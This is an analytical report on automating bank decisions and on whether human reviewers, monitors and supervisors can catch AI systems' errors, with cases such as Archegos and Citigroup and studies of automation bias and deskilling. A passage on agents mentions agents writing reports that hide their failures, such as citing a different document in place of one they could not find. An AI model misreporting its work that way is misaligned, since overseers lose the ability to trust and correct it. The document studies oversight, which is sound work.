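A language model might change the results in either direction. It can read an officer's call notes, which would give it some of the soft information that made overrides valuable. But it may also give different answers when it reads the same file twice, which a scorecard never does. A language model that drafts a credit memo may therefore not have the advantage that the car lender's software had on complex loans.

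Old corporate loans are a poor test of a language model because its training data may include how they turned out. A bank might give the model the accounts of a retailer that borrowed in 2019 and ask whether to approve the loan. If the retailer later went bankrupt, the model may refuse the loan because its training data included news of the bankruptcy, not because of anything in the accounts. Changing the company's name helps, but the model may still identify the company from its figures. A clean test needs loans made after the model's training data end. Corporate loans often take years to go bad, so the bank will probably have replaced the model before it has the results.

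For any published result on credit or compliance decisions, the model's version and the date its training data end matter as much as the accuracy figure. Poor results from a 2023 model are little guide to how a 2026 model will perform. Good results from the newer model are not much more useful if its training data included information about the test cases.

### Archegos

Banks make very large decisions too rarely to test them in experiments. Suppose 1% of corporate loans default when officers decide, and a system could reduce this to 0.8%. To detect this difference reliably, a bank would need about 35,000 loans decided by officers and another 35,000 decided by the system. At 30 loans a week in total, that would take about 45 years.

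A single case can at least show in detail how such decisions go wrong. In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on one client, Archegos, which managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. An outside law firm wrote Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) for a committee of the bank's board, after conducting more than 80 interviews.

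Archegos placed its bets mainly through swaps, contracts under which it received the gains on a share and paid the losses. It deposited margin, a fraction of the position's value, as security. If share prices fell and Archegos couldn't pay, the bank would bear any losses the margin didn't cover. In 2019 Credit Suisse agreed to cut the standard margin on these swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%.

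The bank had two limits on its possible losses from Archegos. One applied to potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank would lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the most extreme cases. The other applied to the loss in a simulated market shock. Archegos repeatedly exceeded both.

| Date | What the figures showed | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure over 10 times its $20 million limit | Risk staff asked the business whether it was comfortable with the margin; it was |
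| July 2020 | $828 million loss in the simulated shock, against a limit of $250 million | Discussed a new system of margins but never introduced it |
| September 2020 | Nearly twice the limit in a milder simulation | Adopted the milder simulation; a new committee discussed Archegos but set no deadline |
| January and February 2021 | Both limits still exceeded | Lowered the client's credit rating, then raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million |
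| March 2021 | Positions of $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client | Asked for better margin terms, which Archegos ignored, and paid it $2.4 billion of excess margin |

The risk software's measurements were good enough to alert staff to the danger. Staff had some excuse for doubting the potential exposure figures, because in January 2020 the bank had changed how it calculated them, but they had no such excuse for doubting the simulated shock. The bank's staff feared losing the client. When risk staff proposed asking for another $1 billion in margin, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business".

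Archegos exceeded the simulated-shock limit in almost every one of the 35 weeks before it defaulted, and the bank kept tolerating it. A system trained to imitate the bank's decisions would have learned to tolerate the breaches too, and the best-fitting model would have allowed the next one with high confidence. A language model would also have learned the bank's reasons: the shares were easy to sell, the bank could end the swaps on any day, and the client had never missed a margin call.

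Training on outcomes would not have solved this. Archegos met its margin calls until the last week, so the data would have recorded every tolerated breach as a good decision. The bank did have one warning example in Malachite, a hedge fund whose limit breaches it had taken too lightly. Malachite defaulted in March 2020, and the bank lost $214 million, far more than the fund's limits allowed for. One such case would have made little difference to a model trained on many tolerated breaches, unless developers had weighted each case by the money lost.

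A simple rule would have been more useful than either kind of training. Software that blocked new bets by any client that had exceeded twice its limit for four weeks would have stopped Archegos from adding to its positions from mid-August 2020. But the people who tolerated the breaches could also have weakened the rule. They changed the simulation when Archegos failed the old one and raised the limits when it exceeded them. An automatic limit works only if the people who earn money from the client cannot change it.

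Archegos could also have satisfied such a rule without becoming much safer. The bank encouraged it to bet against the market as a whole, which reduced the loss in a simulation where all shares fell together. Those bets gave little protection against a fall in the few shares that Archegos owned in huge amounts, which were the ones that collapsed. Software that enforced the limit would have accepted the bets, so somebody had to ask whether the simulation measured the right danger.

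At least one person at the bank, the risk analyst who covered Archegos, was asking questions like that. He complained in 2020 that the business's own risk team was too weak to stand up to clients. After a call with Archegos in February 2021, he grew more worried that it held the same positions at other banks, so that margin calls from several of them could force a sale. He told his superiors, who put Archegos on the agenda of the next committee meeting, but no one there demanded urgent enough action. A person saw the danger and the software measured part of it, but the managers who could have acted did not. The case is therefore poor evidence that machines judge large risks better than people.

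### The five decisions

The evidence supports a different answer for each of the five decisions, and for two of them it is thin.

| Decision | What the evidence favours | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The machine, because a person is too slow | Speed settles it; none of these studies compared accuracy |
| Small consumer loan | The machine in normal times, with people ready to step in when conditions change suddenly | Jansen and colleagues and Khoei studied car loans, which the lender can partly recover by selling the car |
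| Money-laundering alert | Undecided | The bank seldom learns which closed alerts were wrong |
| Corporate loan | The pair, if the officer knows things that the model does not | Costello and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied trade credit and small businesses, not large loans |
| Breach of a trading limit | The machine to detect it and perhaps to block further risk; people to judge what the limit misses | One disaster, and it concerned a client's limits rather than a trading desk's |

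The most important gap in the evidence is on alerts, because banks handle so many of them and vendors are selling systems to do it. In Goldberg's study, models of psychologists' judgements outperformed the psychologists themselves. Those psychologists worked from a file, much as alert analysts do, which gives the machine a slight edge on consistency. The meta-analysis suggests that adding an analyst with no extra information could then make decisions worse, though neither this finding nor Goldberg's comes from a bank.

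A large bank could run the missing experiment itself. It would randomly assign 3,000 alerts in equal numbers to an analyst, a system, or an analyst who sees the system's recommendation. Senior investigators would then review every alert without knowing who or what had decided it. At an hour per alert, the review would take two people most of a year. The investigators would also make mistakes, but they would have time to gather more information, for example by phoning the branch.

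## How often human reviewers catch a machine's errors

An analyst reviews a system's recommendations to stop its mistakes, so the key measure of her review is her catch rate, the share of the system's errors that she notices. A bank can't calculate this rate from its audit trail, because an error she missed is recorded the same way as a correct decision she approved.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's output and to do less checking of their own because they have it. An analyst may close an alert because the system recommends closing it, even though the evidence in the file clearly supports keeping it open. She may also overlook a suspicious account because the system did not flag it.

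In a 1999 study, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-authors gave students a simulated flying task. Some of the students had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, usually correctly. When the aid failed to flag a problem, these students were more likely to miss it than students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended a wrong action, many followed the recommendation even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

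Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it. Much of this research comes from aviation and similar work, where a person watches a display while doing other tasks. A bank analyst opens each file separately, so she is less likely to miss a case, but when the queue is long, the other files still take some of her attention.

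In experiments in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict outcomes for loan applicants and criminal defendants with the help of an algorithm's risk estimate. Participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they did not adjust how much they relied on the algorithm based on how well it performed.

### What a 60% catch rate means

A hypothetical system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong. Reviewers check every decision, catch 60% of the errors and wrongly flag 2% of the sound decisions.

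| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound decisions | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 229 | 9,771 | 10,000 |

The reviewers miss 20 errors and raise 229 flags, of which only 30, or 13%, are right. If every flag reversed the decision, the bank would have 219 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without any review. For the review to be worthwhile, either somebody has to check the flags again or a missed error has to cost at least 6.6 times as much as a wrong reversal. Missing a money launderer probably does cost that much, but mispricing a small loan may not.

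At a minute per decision, the review takes 167 hours, or about 24 people working seven hours each. Each person reviews around 420 decisions a day, including about two errors. If the developers cut the system's errors to a tenth, each reviewer will see about one every five days. If reviewers still catch the same share of errors, only 3 of the team's 203 daily flags will be right. Reviewers whose flags are nearly always wrong have good reason to raise fewer of them, so the catch rate may well fall as the system improves.

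### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 to test whether they would resist bad advice from AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public do two tasks. In one, participants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well each person would do. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality. The "generic" models used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

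Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. The researchers told those advised by the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those without AI advice slightly favoured women, but those advised by the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender preference but not the preference based on nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

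However, the professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Advice that people mostly ignore can still change the overall result if it is always skewed in the same direction.

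The researchers had told the professionals about the discrimination, so the experiment doesn't show that they failed to notice it. The professionals were also likely to earn more by accepting it, because the researchers estimated that the generic model for lending was about 92% accurate, compared with 85% for the fair one. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the model. The stakes were only a few euros, but a loan officer with a sales target faces a similar conflict.

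### Explanations that made people worse at spotting errors

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an experiment published by the FCA, tested whether people could spot errors. The researchers showed 8,860 British adults five decisions on credit applications and asked them to imagine being the applicant. Participants earned money for each decision they correctly accepted or challenged.

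Three of the five decisions were wrongful refusals. In the first, the algorithm's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have. In the second, it refused an applicant because of past debt collection alone, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of available credit. In the third, it left out an income of £280,000. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations of how the algorithm had decided. The table gives the share of participants who challenged each wrongful refusal and the share who felt confident about challenging decisions.

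| Explanation | False data | Too much weight on one fact | Income left out | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Only the facts it used, and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Those facts, with averages and sources | 94% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 92% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

Participants who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident but caught fewer of its errors of reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible. The extra information may also hide the error. An analyst who reads a language model's reason for closing an alert could make the same mistake, checking whether the reason fits the verdict but not whether the reason is sound.

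Bank reviewers should know more about credit than these participants, but the participants had an easier task. The researchers had warned them about errors, and three of the five decisions were wrong, compared with one in 200 in the example above. Even so, participants who saw the full list of data wrongly challenged 4% of correct approvals and 6% of correct refusals. At 6%, the bank's reviewers would raise about 600 false flags a day instead of 199.

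Only the refusal based on false data gave participants something to check. The other two were wrong according to the researchers' simplified model, but a cautious lender might have defended them. Bank reviewers face the same difficulty, though, because most bad judgements don't contradict anything in the file.

In 2022, Green concluded from this kind of evidence that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He was writing about governments, which often allow a questionable algorithm on condition that an official checks its output. He argued that if officials can't check it reliably, the rule makes a faulty system look legitimate and shifts the blame for its errors onto the officials. He wanted institutions to show that the oversight works before they adopt the system.

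A reviewer who catches 30 of a system's 50 daily errors is better than none if the bank would run the same system either way. But the bank might accept that system over one that makes 10 errors a day because it expects reviewers to catch the errors. It would then have 20 uncaught errors a day, compared with 10 if it had used the other system with no reviewers.

### Two errors at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's securities firm in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's 2024 penalty notice, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

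The trader checked the size of the order, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling down. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, found that 65 of the warnings were blocks that nobody on the desk could override. The trader dismissed the other 646 together without reading them all. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

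Automatic controls kept $255 billion of the order from reaching the trading algorithm and suspended another $163 billion after trading began. The algorithm was also spreading its sales over the day. Citigroup therefore sold only $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later, and it lost $48 million.

The firm also had people to monitor its orders. The team responsible was on leave that day and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the trader placed the order. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders but did not escalate them. Its staff were calling other trading desks and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. A third team used software that had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

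The trader found the mistake on a separate risk screen, which showed a rapidly growing short position of $800 million instead of a long position of about $1.1 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had a block on orders above a set total value, and the FCA found that the same block in London would have stopped the entire order. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, an error the Financial Times first reported in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), a payments employee missed it, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after it was posted, when they noticed a problem with the bank's account balances.

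Citigroup credited a customer with $81 trillion instead of $280 after an employee entered the payment by hand in a system staff rarely used and did not remove the 15 zeros already in one field, according to The Daily Hodl's *Third-Largest US Bank Adds $81,000,000,000,000 To Customer’s Account Balance* (2025). No money left the bank. Citigroup said a payment of that size could not have gone through anyway, according to Shibu (2025) in *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280*. That may be true of $81 trillion, but a smaller error might not have been blocked. The bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, according to Lang (2025) in *Bank error in your favor*.

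A person made the original mistake in both cases, so neither measures how well people catch an AI system's errors. But in both, the people who checked the transaction itself missed the mistake, and someone who was looking at its effect on a different screen or set of figures found it.

### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

In the example with 50 errors a day, the first reviewers miss 20. If a second group also catches 60% and its mistakes are unrelated to the first group's, it will find 12 of those 20 and leave 8. But if 15 of the 20 got through because the system gave convincing but wrong reasons, the second group will read the same reasons and probably accept them too. If it does, it can find at most 5 of the errors, and at least 15 will remain.

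The second group also raises false flags. If a flag from either group counts, the two groups together will flag about 394 sound decisions a day. The bank could instead require both groups to flag a decision before it acts. If the groups' mistakes are unrelated, this would reduce false flags to about 4 a day, but the bank would catch only 18 of the 50 errors.

Two reviewers may also each check less carefully because the other is there. Giving the second reviewer different information should help more than asking for the same check twice. Citigroup, for example, could have shown the second official what the customer's balance would be after the payment.

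### When the reviewer oversees an agent

Agents give reviewers much more to check. An agent that investigates 500 alerts a day, with 30 steps per alert, takes 15,000 steps a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds approving each step would need about 42 hours for each day's work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who approve an AI agent's steps soon develop "approval fatigue", meaning they stop paying attention to what they approve. To approve a step properly, the reviewer has to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and foresee what the step will lead to. The paper cites research in which experienced software developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do.

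A reviewer can save time by reading only the final report, but a report based on the wrong customer's file may still look coherent. Agents can also produce reports that hide their failures, for example by citing a different document in place of one they could not find.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review can make the agent worse. If developers treat approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, a tired reviewer who approves any confident summary teaches the agent to write confident summaries. Mackonochie's advice to rerun fixed test cases after every change would help, because the results don't depend on how alert the reviewers were.

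*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper without experiments of its own, and some of its evidence is software developers' own accounts. The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The paper's stronger argument is that the number of steps can grow much faster than the number of reviewers.

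### Testing the remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies but do not test them on agents. Arithmetic and the cases above still give some idea of what each remedy could achieve in a bank.

A bank can plant known errors in the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. If they catch 60 out of 100, the true catch rate for errors of that type is probably between 50% and 70%. The bank has to make sure that a planted error never takes effect, even if a reviewer approves it. Measuring each of the 24 reviewers with the same precision would take 100 planted errors per person, or 50 working days at two per person a day.

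The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. People in the FCA's experiment caught false data far more often than they caught income being ignored, so a bank that planted only false data would badly overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. Planting errors may also make reviewers more attentive, because those who find something every day have a reason to keep looking.

Reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the system's, so that the system can't influence them. In the earlier example of 100 alerts, the system and the analyst were both wrong on only 2, so the bank would get 98 right if a senior investigator settled all their disagreements correctly. But the analyst would have to work through all 100 alerts, so the system would save no labour. Deciding first makes sense for large loans or for a sample of alerts, but not for 10,000 decisions a day.

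Rotating reviewers between tasks should reduce fatigue, but it creates handovers. Eight minutes before the error at Citigroup, the work passed to a desk that normally watched clients' orders and did not usually deal with suspended orders from the bank's own traders. A bank that rotates its reviewers should plant some test errors just after a handover.

The audit trail can show whether reviewers are spending less time per case while approving just as many, or have stopped asking for more information. These are only indirect signs of careless review, since reviewers also get faster with experience. If managers set a minimum time per case, some reviewers will leave the file open and do something else.

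Automated monitors can check every decision and send only the doubtful ones to people. Banks have a strong financial reason to want this. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Pan proposes measuring what each human check catches. His company sells technology to banks, but these measurements would be just as useful to sceptics of automation.

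The FSB expects AI monitors to alert people when an agent's performance drops or it drifts outside its set limits, according to The Asian Banker. Some securities regulators are also experimenting with AI that evaluates other AI systems.

A good monitor could help fewer reviewers catch more errors. Suppose it picks out 500 of the 10,000 decisions, including 45 of the 50 errors. About one file in eleven then contains an error, and six reviewers can spend five minutes on each file. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 80%, they will find 36 errors, compared with the 30 that 24 people found by reading everything.

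But a monitor built on the same underlying model as the system may fail to flag the same bad reasoning. If it flags only 20 of the 50 errors, even perfect reviewers can't find more than 20, and the bank would have done better without it. The reviewers would have no way of noticing the other 30, just as the Citigroup team had no way of noticing the 226 alerts its software filtered out.

To find out, the bank can have people carefully review 200 randomly chosen decisions each day from those the monitor passes. The sample will contain about one error every two weeks with the good monitor and about three a week with the poor one.

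## What skills supervisors need, and whether they last

Samples, planted errors and automated monitors are of little use to a bank unless somebody can interpret the results. This is the job of the bank's staff who supervise its systems, from the analyst who reviews alerts to the executive accountable for the systems. They need several skills, some of which may fade once the systems do the daily work.

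### A sudden fall in alerts

Suppose a bank's monitoring software raises about 2,000 money-laundering alerts a week, and a second system closes most of them. One Monday, a supervisor sees that last week's total was 1,440.

She needs to know what volume to expect. If alerts are independent events, a weekly count of 2,000 typically varies by about 45 through chance, so a drop of 560 needs another explanation. Two public holidays or a recent rule change meant to reduce false alerts might explain it, but she checks and finds neither.

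She then traces the data to its source. Six million transactions left the bank's payment systems and six million reached the monitoring software, so no records are missing. But cash deposits make up 10% of the transactions at the source and only 3% in the monitoring software. Alerts about cash have fallen from 800 to 240, while the number of other alerts hasn't changed.

Her knowledge of the bank's products and customers helps her find the cause. She knows that the bank updated its deposit machines the weekend before, and that café owners don't suddenly stop depositing cash. The updated machines label cash deposits as transfers, so the cash rules ignore them. Someone who knew only the data might have concluded that customers were using less cash.

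A drift report, which compares the current mix of inputs with an earlier period, should have caught this. Many such reports use the population stability index, which adds up the following over all categories:

PSI = Σ (share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)

A common rule of thumb treats an index below 0.1 as stable. The share of cash fell from 10% to 3% and the share of everything else rose from 90% to 97%, so the index is 0.084 + 0.005, or about 0.09. The report therefore shows green, although seven in ten cash deposits have lost their label. To read the report properly, the supervisor has to know that a small category can almost vanish without moving the index much.

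To measure how serious the fault is, she reviews 100 of the deposits that should have raised an alert and decides which to escalate. If she would escalate 10, the bank is missing about 56 escalations a week, or somewhere between 30 and 100 given the sample size. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well she judges the cases.

Finally, somebody needs the authority to act. Switching off the system that closes alerts wouldn't help here, because the missing alerts never reach it. The bank has to restore the machines' old software, which probably belongs to another department. Bank of America's testers and the Credit Suisse analyst who worried about Archegos each saw a problem but couldn't make anyone fix it.

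If the system that closes alerts were faulty, stopping it would also require people to take over its work. At ten minutes per alert, 2,000 alerts a week would occupy nearly ten people. A bank that had kept only three would fall behind by almost 1,400 alerts a week, so its managers would be very reluctant to use their authority to stop the system.

### What each role requires

No one person needs all these skills to the same depth.

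| Role | Main skills | Contribution in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | Deciding cases by hand; knowing products and customers | Notices that alerts about cafés have almost disappeared; decides the sample |
| Model validator | Tracing data; reading drift reports; estimating normal volumes | Looks behind the index of 0.09 and finds the wrong label |
| Senior manager | Knowing roughly what to expect; weighing the harm of stopping against that of continuing | Asks why alerts fell by 28%; orders the old software back |
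| Auditor | Following records independently; checking that controls work as described | Follows ten deposits from the machine to the monitoring software; finds out who knew and when |

A senior manager has to recognise when an answer is too reassuring, such as Metro Bank's figure that 0.48% of customers were outside monitoring, without having to calculate a stability index herself.

Validators may be the hardest to find. Participants in the Bank of England roundtables suggested a shortage of AI skills as one possible reason for the slow pace of second-line risk functions. Banks can hire people who understand models, but many of them will never have decided how to handle an alert.

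### Bainbridge's argument

The same question came up decades earlier with industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make an operator's remaining work harder. Designers leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. By then she is out of practice, but she needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong.

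Knowledge fades, as manual skill does. People recall what they use often. Bainbridge thought they learn how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results, so she expected classroom teaching without practice to have little effect. She also reported a concern that people supervising automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would not have.

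Watching a system doesn't replace practice. Experiments on vigilance have found that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and nobody did at Starling.

Bainbridge was writing about processes that can fail within seconds, whereas a bank usually has hours or days to investigate a fall in alerts. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Supervisors' slower reactions therefore matter less in a bank, but their loss of knowledge matters just as much. Bainbridge's final irony applies particularly well to banks. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their supervisors get the least practice.

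### Seven years of good software

An accounting firm in Northern Europe discovered how much its staff had forgotten only after it removed their software. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with the firm's accountants and managers. Since 2008, a program had calculated the depreciation of clients' buildings, machines and vehicles and produced their tax reports. In 2015, the firm moved all its accounting to a single system that lacked this function.

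Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about figures that didn't match. Depreciation for tax can differ from depreciation in a company's accounts, and somebody has to record the difference. The old program had recorded it automatically, and one accountant said the staff hadn't known it needed doing. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier to trace the errors.

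The firm had taken precautions. The program could explain its calculations, and one accountant had the job of attending outside courses and teaching the others. But the staff rarely looked at the explanations, and one recalled tuning out during the internal training. They were legally responsible for the program's reports but sent them to the tax agency without checking them. The program had worked so well that neither staff nor managers saw any reason for concern. The accountant who taught the others left soon after the firm decided to drop the program.

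The accountants recovered their skills by working backwards from old client files, writing manuals and attending compulsory training. They were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change.

The study drew on 25 interviews at one firm and had no tests of the accountants' skills from before the program was introduced. Two of the accountants had joined the department at about that time, so they may never have fully learned what they later couldn't do. Failure to learn a skill should worry a bank more than forgetting it, because it could happen to every new recruit.

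### Doctors with and without AI

Medical studies have measured performance directly. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. From then on, the same doctors worked with or without the tool depending on the date. The study looked only at examinations done without AI. In about three months before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648. Inexperience was not the problem, since each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

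The before-and-after comparison was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, and although the researchers adjusted for age and sex, other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The doctors may have lost skill, or they may have come to expect marks on the screen.

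*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The figures are the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

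| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but they kept almost none of that gain after losing the tool, once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. The group's 36.3% in the last phase overstated its performance because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few of those examinations. A junior analyst could likewise produce good work with a system's help and learn little from it.

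The trial's results don't rule out a moderate effect. Those three doctors each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the true rate for the less experienced group could be anywhere from about 27% to 39%. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in Poland may have been temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other days. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study rather than an established effect.

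The two studies suggest that a bank should test its analysts' unaided work before it installs a system. If it starts testing afterwards, the system may already have lowered their performance, and the bank would then overestimate the system's benefit. If analysts do badly on their first day without the system, the bank should test them again a week later before concluding that they have lost the skill.

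### Whether new skills can replace old ones

Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues accept that losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more, as with drivers who no longer change gear by hand. Even at the accounting firm, the accounting manager considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had simply caught his team off guard, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024).

No bank needs underwriters who can calculate a credit score by hand. Supervisors can also learn new skills, such as comparing record counts or planting a fictional customer, that help them catch some faults better than years of casework would.

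The argument works best where the bank soon learns whether a decision was right. Customers report most card fraud, so a bank can measure its fraud software against their reports even if no analyst could judge a payment by eye. But the bank seldom learns which money-laundering alerts it was wrong to close, so it has to judge that system mainly by the opinion of people who can decide alerts themselves. If those people lose the skill, the bank can still check that the system is running, but not whether its decisions are good.

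Corporate lending falls in between, because the bank learns the outcome, but often years later. Intuition's *AI in bank operations* describes an experienced credit officer who overrules a low-risk rating because the borrower depends heavily on one customer. Intuition sells training to banks, so it has a commercial interest in promoting such expertise, but a drift report wouldn't reveal one borrower's reliance on a single customer.

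### Where the next supervisors will come from

Banks plan to cut many of the jobs where people now learn these skills. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, Standard Chartered planned in May 2026 to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030. HSBC was considering cutting around 20,000 jobs, assuming AI would help it shrink its middle and back offices. Nordea planned to cut up to 1,500 jobs.

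The same article reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA), which sets rules for banks in the European Union, had been meeting national authorities to make sure that people adequately oversee the work AI takes over, including repetitive middle- and back-office tasks. Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, wanted people to check results at several points in a chain of AI processes rather than only at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui said the technology to fully automate compliance tasks such as identity checks already existed, but banks had to keep at least some human on the loop.

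Those checks need experienced people, and cutting analyst jobs may eventually leave a bank short of them. Imagine a bank with 300 alert analysts and 20 senior investigators. If investigators stay for eight years, the bank needs two or three new ones a year. If analysts stay for three years, about 100 leave the job each year, and the bank can promote the best two or three. If it cuts to 30 analysts, only about 10 leave each year, so it has to promote one in four of them. Those it promotes will also have spent their time reviewing a system's work instead of deciding alerts themselves. The shortage may take years to appear, because the existing investigators will still be there.

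The cuts may be smaller than planned. Sebastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation told Insurance Journal that labour shortages, an ageing population and strong unions may lead European banks to retrain staff instead. J.P. Gownder of the research firm Forrester said that productivity statistics didn't yet show the boom needed to replace people on a large scale. Retraining would keep experienced analysts in the bank, but because the workforce is ageing, it only postpones the loss of their experience unless the bank also trains beginners.

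A bank could hire a few trainees to become supervisors and have them decide alerts without the system's help. One study cited by Pedersen and colleagues found that trainee doctors needed 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate. If learning to judge alerts took 500 cases, a 2% sample of 100,000 alerts a year would train four people, which is more than the bank in the example needs.

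### A programme for keeping the skills

A team of 20 reviewers could maintain its skills by regularly deciding cases by hand, running drills with planted faults, setting a pass mark and recording the share of faults caught. The evidence for this programme is indirect, since it comes mostly from the failures above, but it would be cheap to try.

Each reviewer would decide ten alerts a week without seeing the system's answer, which would take about 100 minutes. Bainbridge similarly suggested a short period of manual control in every shift at industrial plants. Two reviewers would decide each alert separately, and a senior investigator would discuss their disagreements with them. The discussion matters as much as the cases, because reviewers can't learn from mistakes that nobody points out.

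Every three months, the team would also spend half a day looking for a fault in a copy of the whole alert process. One drill might use wrongly labelled cash deposits, and another might use a sanctions list with most of the names missing. Some drills should contain no fault, so that people don't learn to report one every time. Each drill would include the manager who can stop the system, and the bank would measure the time from the first sign of trouble to her decision.

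Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Running drills on a copy of the system avoids this problem. When a bank plants errors in the live queue to test reviewers, it should tell them afterwards which errors were planted, so that they don't overestimate how often the system is wrong. Bainbridge also noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The drills should therefore vary, and trainers should assess how people searched as well as whether they found the fault.

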